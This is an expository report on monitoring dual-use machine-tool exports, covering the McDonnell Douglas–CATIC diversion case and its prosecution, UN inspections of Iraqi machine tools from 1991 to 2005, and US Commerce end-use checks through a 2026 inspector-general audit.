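In the March inventory, McDonnell Douglas staff counted the machines in Tianjin but not those in Nanchang, which they did not see until August, according to a late 1995 Commerce enforcement memo reproduced in the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*. In July, CATIC had assured McDonnell Douglas in a letter that it had unpacked nothing in Nanchang, but the August visitors found the press there inside a building with a foundation made for it.

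No American official went to Nanchang to check, because the Chinese government objected to post-shipment verification. The U.S. government therefore depended on McDonnell Douglas's account, and American documents conflict on what the company saw. According to the enforcement memo, CATIC had made the press operational. GAO reports that the building had no electricity in August and that the press was still not connected to power or hydraulics the following February. GAO's version is more likely to be right, because the U.S. Attorney's Office said when it announced charges in 1999 that the Chinese military aerospace industry had used none of the equipment. Prosecutors would have had strong reason to mention it if the press had run.

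On August 1, McDonnell Douglas asked the government for permission to leave the six machines in Nanchang, where the factory would use them to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce told the company in September that it would not agree. McDonnell Douglas then proposed moving the machines to a Shanghai plant responsible for final assembly of the Trunkliner, and the departments approved this in February 1996. By then, five of the six machines had been in Shanghai for about a week.

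Commerce's enforcement office was even slower to act. In September 1995 a Commerce official told other departments that the office was looking into the diversion, but it did not open a case until November 7, after a formal request from the Defense Department. GAO puts the delay at six months, though its dates give seven. A senior Commerce official said the department had expected to correct the problem through licensing, by suspending licenses or having the machines moved. Commerce also told GAO that it had needed to keep McDonnell Douglas cooperative.

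The Los Angeles investigators who took the case asked within three weeks for a temporary denial order, which would have cut CATIC off from all American exports. Headquarters refused, saying that such an order is meant to prevent an imminent violation, not to punish a past one, and that the evidence did not meet that standard. The investigators had argued in their memo that a violation was imminent because unused machines were still in Nanchang and Tianjin and the factory had already installed one of them.

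### What caught the diversion

Commerce and Defense officials told GAO that the conditions had been effective. They pointed out that McDonnell Douglas's inspection had detected the diversion promptly. A senior Commerce official added that CATIC's written assurance gave the government leverage to have the machines moved before anyone misused them.

The claim about detection is mostly right. The storage condition did not stop CATIC from using three sites when the license allowed one, but it made the breach easy to recognize. A machine at a second address violated the license whatever CATIC meant to do with it, so inspectors did not have to judge intentions or understand metalworking. They also did not have to wait for a factory to open, because the inspection duty covered the storage site. McDonnell Douglas found the breach 34 days after the last shipment and reported it 11 days later.

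It is less clear that the assurance provided leverage. The last machine reached an approved site 500 days after the inventory, and for part of that time CATIC was trying to sell the six machines to Nanchang. Commerce had other means of pressure. It had suspended the licenses for four profilers that CATIC had already bought, and according to the enforcement memo, companies in the CATIC group had further American license applications pending. The assurance may have helped, but the record does not show whether it added anything to these other pressures.

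CATIC seems to have planned to use Nanchang from early on. Officials from Nanchang inspected some of the equipment in Ohio in 1993, before CATIC signed the contract. According to the New York Times report that Solomon reprinted, satellite photographs showed a building for the stretch press under construction in Nanchang while CATIC was still telling American officials that the equipment would go to Beijing. Investigators found the photographs only after the diversion. If licensing officials had had them in 1994, they would have had reason to doubt the application before any equipment left Ohio.

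China argues that CATIC dropped the machining center for commercial reasons, after a planned joint venture with Monitor fell through. *Absurd Logic* adds that CATIC would not have left the four most advanced machines in the United States if it had wanted them for military use. That is a fair point about the profilers, but it does not explain the building in Nanchang. The lease was also temporary, and the suspension then kept the profilers in the United States.

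The inspections also depended on a company with a conflict of interest. McDonnell Douglas reported the diversion, and Boeing stresses that it did so promptly and then retrieved the machines. But the report put a $1 billion customer in trouble, and four months later the company asked the government to let that customer's arrangement stand. Commerce had to rely on information from a company it might need to investigate, and it depended on that company even more because the Chinese government refused to allow official visits.

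The controls on use remained untested because the meters, the passwords and the government's visit to the factory all depended on the machines being installed. When GAO toured the Shanghai plant in August 1996, most of the machines were still in crates beside an unfinished building. The embassy official who had visited in April could not inspect all of the more than 100 crates, but found parts of every machine except the stretch press. Shanghai officials told GAO that they already had two stretch presses and did not plan to use the new one, although McDonnell Douglas had maintained that the program needed all of the machines.

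According to the Chinese table, by mid-1999 one five-axis machine was running, both measuring machines were in use, and the press was back in its packaging for lack of money. The plant had replaced or refitted the control systems on at least five machines. This was ordinary maintenance for equipment of that age. American experts had told GAO that machine tools were easy to upgrade with new electronics and software. But password protection works only in the controller where it is installed, so every new controller would need it again. The table does not mention passwords or meters.

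### Hours and parts

Before the licenses went out, some officials commented that a meter might record how long a machine had been running but not what it was making. Ten hours spent cutting a landing gear part would produce the same reading whether the part was for an airliner or an attack aircraft.

A meter could still help if officials knew how long the approved parts took to make. Suppose one part needs six hours of machine time and the logbook lists 50 of them. The meter should then have advanced by about 300 hours, and a reading of 900 would leave 600 unexplained. Setup, test cuts and scrapped parts also use machine time, so only a large gap would suggest work missing from the logbook. False logbook entries could make the figures agree unless an inspector also counted the finished parts. None of the 14 conditions required McDonnell Douglas to supply standard times for the parts, although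 it had designed the aircraft and was well placed to estimate them.

The readings would have been more useful for judging spare capacity. Use of only a few hours a week would have confirmed the Defense Intelligence Agency's view that the program did not need the machine, while use day and night for a program half its original size would have been suspicious.

An official made a similar objection to the reports from McDonnell Douglas's staff, noting that the staff could tell that a part did not belong to a Trunkliner, but not whether it was for a weapon or another commercial product. This objection is weaker than the one about meters because the license allowed only Trunkliner and offset parts. Any other part was a violation, and the staff could have reported it without knowing what it was for. The government would still have had to find out how much harm the violation did.

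### Charges and fines

A grand jury indicted McDonnell Douglas, CATIC and several others on October 19, 1999, four and a half years after the company's report. The 16 counts concerned false statements and omissions in the license applications for 13 of the machines. Prosecutors alleged that McDonnell Douglas had hidden from licensing officials that the Trunkliner contract was in jeopardy and under negotiation. They also alleged that CATIC had sold some of the controlled equipment to Nanchang before anyone applied for a license. Boeing called it "preposterous" to claim that CATIC had never planned a machining center, and said that McDonnell Douglas had passed on everything CATIC told it.

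The only American individual charged was Robert Hitt, who ran the China program at McDonnell Douglas's Douglas Aircraft subsidiary. He faced a single count of conspiracy, which had a five-year time limit for prosecution. Prosecutors argued that the conspiracy lasted until the machines reached China in March 1995. A district judge disagreed and dismissed the charge in 2000, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2001, with one judge dissenting. The grand jury had attributed only one goal to all the defendants, which was to obtain the licenses, and Commerce issued those on September 14, 1994. Only the Chinese defendants were accused of wanting to divert the machines. The government's lawyers also conceded that the charge would stand even if the ship had sunk on the way, which suggested to the court that delivery was not part of the shared plan.

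On that reading, the indictment came 35 days too late. Commerce had taken seven months to open a case, but investigators and prosecutors then had almost four years to bring the charge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Charge Dismissed Against McDonnell Douglas Exec*, the other defendants still faced trial only because their lawyers had agreed to waive the time limit.

The only conviction concerned where the stretch press would be stored. USINFO's *Chinese Company To Pay Fine for Export License Violations* (2001) gives the Justice Department's account of the case against TAL Industries, CATIC's subsidiary in California. In April 1994 a TAL manager certified that the press would be stored in a named warehouse in Beijing until the factory was complete. It never went there, and in February 1995 CATIC and TAL had it shipped to Nanchang. Where the press had gone was much easier to establish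 than whether CATIC had seriously intended to build a machining center. TAL pleaded no contest in May 2001. It paid a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $1.32 million, and lost its export privileges for ten years. CATIC received a five-year ban, which Commerce suspended on condition that it obeyed the rules.

McDonnell Douglas settled on November 14, 2001, paying a civil penalty of $2.12 million, and the Justice Department dropped the criminal charges. Boeing (2001) said the settlement confirmed that McDonnell Douglas had done nothing wrong and was paying only because a licensee is strictly liable for what others do. The Commerce Department (2001) said it resolved allegations that the company had made false and misleading statements and had broken its license conditions. The settlement did not resolve this disagreement. The penalty was the maximum for the alleged violations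 and the second-largest civil fine Commerce had ever imposed in an export control case. It was about 1.5 times the price of the licensed machine tools and roughly 0.2% of the value of the Trunkliner program.

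## UN monitoring of machine tools in Iraq

A few years before the McDonnell Douglas sale, Britain licensed machine tool exports to Iraq on the basis of a stated civilian use, although some in its government knew that Iraq was making weapons with such tools. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to work out what Iraq had bought, and then monitored the tools more closely than anyone had monitored dual-use machine tools before.

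### Matrix Churchill

Matrix Churchill was a British maker of computer-controlled lathes, which turn a workpiece against a cutting tool. In March 1991, a defense minister told Parliament that Matrix Churchill's ultimate holding company was the Al Arabi Trading Company, an Iraqi firm, according to *Iraq* in Hansard, the official record of debates. Iraq therefore had a stake in a company that sold it machine tools.

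Customs officials investigated two of the company's contracts. One was with the Chilean firm Industrias Cardoen, for machine tools that Iraq would use to make fuses for shells. The other was directly with Nassr, an Iraqi engineering establishment, for tools to make parts of multiple rocket launchers. Britain granted licenses for both because the stated use was civilian.

Between August 1988 and July 1990, junior ministers agreed to interpret the guidelines on defense sales to Iraq more liberally, which let through machine tools that Britain had prohibited. According to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*, the ministers told neither Parliament nor the customs service. In November 1989, a trade minister assured an MP that officials examined all license applications carefully and that he had no reason to believe Matrix Churchill had broken the rules (Hansard, 1989).

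Customs officers acted on West German intelligence from 1990 and prosecuted the company's directors for deceiving the licensing authorities. At the trial, the former trade minister Alan Clark admitted advising toolmakers to stress civilian uses, according to SourceWatch's *Scott Report*. The case collapsed in November 1992, when it emerged that the government had known about the exports. Two directors received compensation in 2001, according to SourceWatch's *Arms-to-Iraq affair*.

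Accounts differ on how senior the people in the British government were who knew about the machine tools' military use. A speech in the US Congressional Record in January 1993 blamed the highest levels of the Thatcher and Major governments. MEED's account of the official inquiry under the judge Richard Scott supports a narrower claim, that junior ministers relaxed the rules. The MP Peter Hain, in Hansard (1996), cited the inquiry's finding that a civil servant had written to defense ministers about Matrix Churchill lathes supplying shells to Iraq. Unlike MITI, which had failed to check Toshiba's false description, some British ministers already knew what a better check would have shown.

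### A right to go anywhere

Security Council resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, required Iraq to give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile with a range over 150 kilometers. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the nuclear program. Iraq could still build shorter-range missiles, so it could legally keep many of its machine tools and use them to make missile parts. The inspectors had to make sure that Iraq did not also use them to make parts for prohibited missiles.

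Resolution 715 approved the two bodies' monitoring plans in October 1991. Inspectors could enter any site immediately, copy any record, interview staff, tag equipment and install cameras. In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Dillon and Baute, who led the IAEA's team one after the other, call these rights "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". China, for example, had refused to let American officials visit the machines in Nanchang.

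Iraq called the plans unlawful, according to a United Nations chronology, and did not accept resolution 715 until November 26, 1993, so full monitoring began only in 1994. UNSCOM described the result in a long report of January 1999. Two ambassadors had it circulated to the Security Council through their *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999).

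### Inventories, tags and cameras

Monitoring began with Iraq's declarations. Every six months, Iraq had to report its listed equipment and the sites that held it. Each set of missile declarations alone ran to about 1,000 pages. The aim was an inventory of all dual-use items (United Nations, 1994). Teams of experts then made baseline visits to compare the declarations with the factories. In early 1994 they surveyed 33 missile-related facilities, followed the production process in each, and decided which machines to tag and where to put cameras.

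UNSCOM eventually had more than 300 sites in its database. About 80 were on the missile list, which covered most of the machine tools in its care. The main groups received very different levels of attention:

| Type of missile site | Number | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Key sites that developed, tested or built missiles | 12 | Frequent visits without notice, cameras, tags, and a report of every equipment move |
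| Supporting sites that made parts or tooling | 18 | Less intensive visits to check the type and number of parts |
| Dual-use sites with no declared missile work | 20 | Infrequent visits, and cameras on particular items |
| Former weapons sites, mostly abandoned | 8 | Mainly overflights |
| Military sites with permitted missiles | About 10 | An initial round of visits, then few |

Inspectors put tamper-proof tags on 38 pieces of dual-use equipment in the missile area and labeled 291 items of equipment and material in the nuclear area. Inspectors could use a tag to confirm that a machine was the one in the inventory and had not been moved, but not to find out what the machine had made. Tags also covered only some of the equipment. UNSCOM's successor later had records of 340 pieces of equipment for making missile hardware, so inspectors must have relied on declarations and visits for many machines.

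To monitor how Iraq used its machine tools, UNSCOM chose about 50 "check points", production stages that a critical component had to pass through before Iraq could assemble a missile. One was flow forming, in which a machine presses metal over a spinning form to make a thin-walled tube, in this case a section of an engine's combustion chamber. By counting the sections, inspectors could estimate how many missiles Iraq had built or could build. If a machine had made 30 sections and Iraq could account for only 20, the other 10 might have gone to an undeclared project.

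Most check points were under continuous camera surveillance, with 74 cameras at 15 missile sites. The cameras recorded time-lapse video on site, and many could send pictures by radio to the monitoring center in Baghdad. By August 1996 the IAEA could also view these pictures at its headquarters in Vienna, according to its report *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). Other sensors recorded how much electricity a site used. Like the hour meters in the McDonnell Douglas licenses, these sensors could reveal unexpected activity but not which part was on the machine. UNSCOM was also studying recorders for the control units of production equipment, which might have come closer to showing what a machine had cut.

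UNSCOM called inspectors its most valuable tool and did not consider the cameras and sensors effective on their own. Its missile team of five to seven people made about 350 visits a year, mostly without notice, to check tags, watch the work and compare it with Iraq's declarations. By October 1997 the IAEA had also made more than 1,000 monitoring visits, mostly without notice, according to its *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997).

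Iraq sometimes had warning of inspections that were meant to be without notice. Iraqi officials followed the inspectors' movements and seem to have worked out when and where some visits would happen. UNSCOM's chemical team needed five to six hours to drive from Baghdad to sites in the north and south, and helicopter crews had to give Iraq about 12 hours' notice of the area they would fly over. In July 1996, guards kept a joint team waiting for two hours outside a factory in an army camp.

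UNSCOM needed a large organization to monitor one country. It spent about $35 million a year and had more than 200 long-term staff, plus some 700 visiting specialists a year. Governments lent most of the experts, paid their salaries and supplied surveillance aircraft, so the full cost was higher. Many inspectors stayed only three months under this arrangement, and UNSCOM found that members of the chemical team took about two of those months to learn the sites.

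### Notice of new deliveries

An inventory of Iraq's machine tools would go out of date whenever Iraq bought another one. Security Council Resolution 1051, adopted in March 1996, therefore required both Iraq and the exporting state to notify a joint UNSCOM–IAEA unit in New York of each planned delivery. Iraq then had to declare the item's arrival and end use, which inspectors could check at the factory. If inspectors found an unreported item and Iraq had no adequate explanation, they could destroy or remove the item.

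UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, expressed "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq had not diverted the items this system covered (UNMOVIC, 2006). But this was an easy test of the system, because sanctions kept imports low and most of the work concerned humanitarian aid. UNSCOM had also conceded in 1999 that it could not count on detecting an unreported prohibited import if Iraq stored it or used it at a site not on the list. Some exporting states did not understand which items they had to report.

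### What inspectors found and missed

In its first nuclear declaration, in 1991, Iraq said it had nothing to declare. Dillon and Baute describe how inspectors then used overhead images from other governments to find an army barracks where Iraq was hiding uranium enrichment equipment. Iraq obstructed the inspectors' access, and it admitted to an enrichment program only after a high-level delegation visited Baghdad.

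Once routine monitoring was running, the IAEA's visits revealed no prohibited equipment or activity, but its separate searches found gaps in Iraq's account. In 1997 inspectors dug up a few undeclared parts of uranium separation equipment at a liquid nitrogen plant. Iraq had also ordered a machine for winding carbon fiber in mid-1990, to make rotors for enrichment centrifuges. The machine left Switzerland in February 1991, passed through Singapore and reached Jordan that July. The IAEA found it there in November 1995, 18 months after starting an investigation based on public information.

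UNSCOM caught Iraq in several omissions, including two that cameras and tags at declared factories had not revealed. In early 1996 its inspectors visited a site that was not on their list and found a pilot plant for ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient in missile propellant. Iraq had started the project in 1995 without reporting it. Investigators also established that in 1995 Iraq had imported prohibited gyroscopes, which could have guided long-range missiles.

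The largest correction came after Hussein Kamal, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programs, left the country in August 1995. Iraq handed over a large collection of documents, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had misled it for four years. Iraq also admitted to a secret project to turn antiaircraft missiles into surface-to-surface ones. It said it had dropped the project more than two years earlier, before the full set of tags and cameras was in place, so this case provides little evidence of how well they worked. But UNSCOM concluded that other prohibited activities had continued under its monitoring.

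In January 1999 UNSCOM judged that it could reliably monitor declared missile work and any machines it had identified. It could not be sure of detecting design work or a few prototypes, even at listed factories, because staff could remove the evidence before an inspection team arrived. Larger production would take longer to clear away, and UNSCOM thought it had "a fair chance" of detecting it over time.

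### Four years without inspectors

UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Iraq then refused to let it return, according to the Washington Institute. The Security Council created a successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), in December 1999, but Iraq did not admit its inspectors for almost three years. No inspections had taken place since 1998 when Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) described cameras and air samplers that the UN had installed in Iraq in 1995.

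Inspectors returned on November 27, 2002, under resolution 1441, when an American invasion looked likely. Over the next 16 weeks, the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), inspectors accounted for every critical machine tool they had previously inspected and tagged. They also found new machine tools at a few sites and, at a few others, machines that had not worked in 1998 but had since been refitted.

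Inspectors successfully used the tags and inventories to resume the record after a gap of nearly four years, but these did not show what the machines had made in the meantime. To find that out, the IAEA needed documents, samples and interviews. It found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, though it ran out of time to finish its assessment.

The missile program gives better evidence of what the inspectors' presence achieved. Before 1998, UNSCOM set technical limits, such as a maximum diameter of 600 millimeters for liquid-fuel missiles. Iraq never formally accepted these limits, but it produced no missiles that broke them while inspectors were there. After the inspectors left, it developed the Al Samoud 2, which an international panel judged capable of flying beyond 150 kilometers. UNMOVIC's *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) attributes the return to prohibited work partly to the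 inspectors' absence and partly to available foreign parts and experience from earlier projects. Iraq was legally required to comply throughout, so the legal requirement alone did not restrain it.

The threat of force probably explains much of the access in 2002 and 2003. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003, that inspectors had faced far fewer difficulties than UNSCOM had, and that this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, suggested something similar about Iraq's recent cooperation. Resolution 1441 had also strengthened the inspectors' rights, but they already had the right to enter any site immediately. The bigger change was that refusing had become more dangerous for Iraq. The use of force could also end monitoring, as it had in 1998.

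ElBaradei still planned to put Iraq's capable flow-forming machines under 24-hour camera surveillance. UNMOVIC teams were tagging the equipment used to make the Al Samoud 2 missile, according to UN News' *UN monitors continue inspections at Al Samoud 2 missile sites in Iraq*. Inspections stopped on March 17, 2003, just before the invasion.

### The machines disappear

In an October 1, 2004 letter to the Security Council, ElBaradei reported "widespread and apparently systematic dismantlement" at sites the IAEA had monitored (IAEA, 2004). Satellite images showed that entire buildings were gone. The buildings had housed milling, turning and flow-forming machines that carried IAEA seals. The agency had traced some industrial items from monitored sites to other countries, but none of the high-quality dual-use equipment.

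UNMOVIC examined satellite images of 378 of the 411 sites it had inspected before the war. By May 2005 it had found that 109 of them had been at least partly cleared. It concluded from the images and its inventory that 289 of the 340 recorded pieces of equipment for making missile hardware, or 85 percent, were gone. The missing equipment included computer-controlled milling and turning machines, and nearly all of it had been in working order. The Al Samoud factory, where inspectors had been tagging equipment two years earlier, was empty. The equipment figures depend on the inventory, because a satellite image of a demolished workshop does not show which machines had been inside. UNMOVIC could not draw any conclusion about equipment in buildings that were still standing.

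Looting explains at least some of the losses. In an October 2004 letter that ElBaradei (2004) forwarded to the Security Council, an Iraqi official blamed theft and poor security for the loss of other registered materials. RFE/RL (2004) reported that Iraqi authorities were also shipping tons of scrap metal abroad, including equipment with possible weapons uses. Some machines may have ended up as scrap, but nobody established whether others went to new owners intact. UNMOVIC asked Iraq's neighbors whether monitored items had reached them. Iran replied that it had found no such scrap, and Saudi Arabia had not answered by the end of May 2005.

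The IAEA considered its legal mandate still valid. Exporting and importing states were supposed to report any listed machine that left Iraq, and Iraq was supposed to declare changes at monitored sites. By October 2004, the agency had received no such report from any state since its inspectors left. Arms Control Today (2004) noted that the states that had not reported included the United States, which had occupied Iraq for more than a year.

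## US end-use checks from 2000 to 2026

BIS mainly uses end-use checks to find out what happened to an export. It has to keep track of buyers all over the world, but unlike the UN inspectors in Iraq, who could enter any factory without asking, it has no right to do so abroad. According to GAO, BIS made 1,509 checks in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013.

### From shipping record to rating

An export compliance specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations. Once a supervisor approves a check, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and asks the exporter for the shipping papers and a copy of the license with its conditions. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, then arranges the visit with the US embassy and the host government. At the item's final destination, the officer tries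 to account for it and see how the buyer is using it, then recommends a rating. The supervisor makes the final decision.

The ratings and follow-up steps below come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus.

| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS should do next |
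|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the item as the license and the rules allow | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | Signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use | Put the parties on its internal Watch List and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer would not cooperate or had no office at the address | Put the parties on the Watch List and consider them for the public Unverified List |

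The Watch List flags a company's future license applications for closer review. The Unverified List restricts trade directly, because exporters cannot use license exceptions (standing permissions to ship certain goods without a license) for shipments to a company on it. The Entity List is stricter, because exporters need a license to send a listed company any of the items specified in its entry.

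In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten places abroad. Special agents from the United States traveled in pairs to countries the officers did not cover. The officers made most of the checks. Even if they made only half of those in 2023, each averaged about 69 that year, more than one a week. BIS's enforcement staff grew by 44 percent from 2013 to 2024, roughly in line with the number of checks, but GAO found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Congress has since funded more officers.

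### A visit to every powerful computer

Congress tried to take away BIS's choice of whom to visit when the export was a high-performance computer. In 1996 the executive branch had allowed companies to sell many of these computers without a license if they judged the buyer to be civilian. The following year, several computers sold this way went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. According to the U.S. Code, the act required a visit to "each digital computer" above two billion theoretical operations per second that American companies exported to 50 countries of concern, whether or not the sale had needed a license.

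Officials making these visits were to note the computer's serial number and whether anyone had upgraded it. They were also to ask who had remote access and why, and to judge whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial business.

In the law's first year, exporters reported 390 shipments. According to GAO, the Commerce Department had completed visits for 104 of them, or 27 percent. Of the 286 it had not verified, 187 were in China. The law required American officials to make the visits, but they needed China's permission, which it had not given before an arrangement between the two governments in June 1998. Commerce considered it futile to ask to see computers that had arrived before then or that lacked the end-user certificates the arrangement called for.

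Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable. That count excluded a check still under way that had uncovered a possible diversion, in which a distributor apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of US rules. If suspicious cases take longer to close, counting only closed cases will overstate buyers' compliance.

Even a completed visit had limited value. GAO told the Senate in May 2000 that visits were important for detecting and deterring the physical diversion of computers, but that as traditionally conducted they "do not verify computer end use". Buyers could also link ordinary computers that needed no license into a powerful system. By February 2000, the speed at which a civilian buyer in these countries needed a license had risen from 7 billion operations per second to 20 billion, while the threshold for visits stayed at 2 billion, so the law required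 officials to visit more and more machines that the government no longer thought worth licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* mentions critics who thought the safeguards had not worked, and the possibility that Congress would repeal some of them.

### GAO's 2004 audit

Most goods never had a rule of this kind, and officials chose which buyers to visit. GAO examined the results for fiscal years 2000 to 2002 in 14 "countries of concern", which it picked because they appeared on at least five of 12 government lists. Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for these countries and completed 428 post-shipment verifications, equal to about 6 percent of the licenses. The share of licenses checked was a little lower, because some verifications were for goods that had not needed a license.

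Ninety-nine percent of the licenses carried conditions. Commerce had 54 standard ones, such as a ban on military use, and sometimes wrote others for a particular sale. A license for chipmaking equipment might limit how small the chips' features could be, and one for a chemical might allow its use only for making medicines. The departments used conditions to settle doubts that might otherwise have led them to refuse a sale, so checking compliance was very important.

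GAO found that officials often did not verify license conditions. Of 25 companies it contacted in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, nine said the visiting officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. When asked for them, one Indian company produced its sales contract. Officials made 104 of the 428 visits to the importer instead of the company using the item, and rated 57 of those favorable. They gave more than one in six of their favorable ratings, 62 in all, without seeing the item.

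Many agents also lacked the training to judge what they saw. Of the 26 who answered GAO's survey, over three quarters had no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the visits. About two thirds said they found it easy to assess compliance for machine tools and digital computers. A visit could establish much more when inspectors prepared for it. In February 2003, engineers from Commerce and the Defense Department spent a day studying chipmaking tools before inspecting some in China, and could then conclude that the company had kept to its license conditions.

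A second weakness was that China in particular restricted access. The third was that an unfavorable result had few consequences. Commerce put 53 companies on the Watch List after 81 unfavorable checks worldwide, but those companies could still get licenses. One senior official described an unfavorable check as the opinion of two individuals, not a position agreed among departments. Commerce officials also said that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment verification.

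Commerce replied that GAO had assumed these visits mattered more to license compliance than they did. GAO noted that Commerce's own guidance called them the first line of defense once goods had left the country. Commerce still accepted all three recommendations, and by June 2006 GAO considered them implemented. Agents now had to take the license conditions with them, and a visit counted as successful only if they could check compliance. A new regulation required exporters to give end users the conditions in writing. Commerce also revised its training. These changes addressed the first weakness but not the problem of a government refusing entry.

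### When the host government says no

How much access American officials had in 2003 depended on the country. Hong Kong did not ask for notice. Russia let them in, although some state bodies wanted advance clearance. India had refused access to some sites but opened every one the Americans requested that May. China insisted on set procedures and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of visits each year. Former officials of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China's commerce ministry had a history of obstructing checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). To apply for a license to send China controlled goods worth over $50,000, an American exporter must obtain an End-User Statement from the same ministry, according to BIS's *China Export Control Information*.

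On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began threatening to restrict trade with companies whose government blocked an end-use check. *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023) describes the policy, which Axelrod introduced as head of export enforcement. The host government has 60 days to enable a check. If it does not, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List and, after another 60 days without a check, move it to the Entity List. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), issued the same day as the policy, added 31 Chinese parties, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory. For parties already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

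Under the rule, a company may be listed because of circumstances "outside of its own control". This is harsh on honest buyers, but it gives them a strong reason to press their own government for a visit. Within about a month, affected Chinese organizations were asking American officials for checks, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post.

The number of verifications rose sharply that year. The figures below combine mainland China and Hong Kong and come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

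| Fiscal year | Exports | Post-shipment verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

Fiscal year 2023 began six days before the new policy, so the timing fits. Axelrod told the Senate that China had allowed no checks in the previous two years, and that BIS completed more than 90 in the seven months that followed. By the end of the policy's first year the total had passed 130, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The claim about the previous two years is hard to reconcile with the October rule, which also took nine Chinese parties off the Unverified List because BIS had been able to verify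 them, so some kind of verification must have been possible before the threat took effect.

The end of China's COVID restrictions must have made travel easier, but the policy seems to have changed China's position first. Axelrod himself later dated the better cooperation from the end of the lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But companies were already asking for visits in November 2022, and on December 6 the head of BIS said he was seeing "better behavior", before China dropped most of its restrictions. An American official had also said in the summer of 2022 that, COVID aside, the checks depended on China agreeing to schedule them, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Exclusive-Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified'*.

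The policy cannot explain the whole rise from 62 to 238. Those figures include Hong Kong, which was not demanding notice of visits in 2003, according to GAO. If mainland checks went from none to 130, and all were post-shipment verifications, they would explain about three quarters of the increase. The war in Ukraine may explain some of the rest. BIS's Russia-related checks worldwide rose from 174 to 502 in the same year, and some of those concerned companies in Hong Kong. Officers may also have spent part of 2023 clearing a backlog, which would help explain the drop to 174 verifications in 2024.

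The threat worked only on companies that could still lose access to US-controlled goods. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS removed 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List in August 2023 after completing checks. But BIS was already refusing licenses for most controlled exports to Russia, and it eventually moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

### The inspector general's audits

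In May 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general published an audit of export controls on Russia and Belarus that found serious problems in the office work done before and after site visits. The audit covered 676 end-use checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, of which BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

Specialists chose these checks largely by hand, from spreadsheets and millions of shipping records. A senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS had a guide to targeting priorities, but most of the eight specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind their choices, so nobody could tell afterwards whether BIS had visited the riskiest buyers.

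The auditors examined 157 of the checks in detail and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in BIS's case system. Specialists later produced the documents for 79 of them, but for seven they could not even find the officer's trip report. Supervisors had often decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or shipping papers the officer had collected.

BIS also followed up inconsistently. It had opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to a Watch List entry, and 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. One entry took 706 days. BIS blamed a heavy workload after the new Russia sanctions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had reported some of the same problems in 2020. BIS had responded by writing guides, but these explained only how to enter data.

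In its reply, BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent (132 of 676) had ended in a "non-favorable" rating. But only 5.6 percent were rated unfavorable, meaning BIS had found signs of a violation. In another 14 percent, the officer could not complete the check. Failing to find a company at its stated address is useful information, but it does not show where the goods went.

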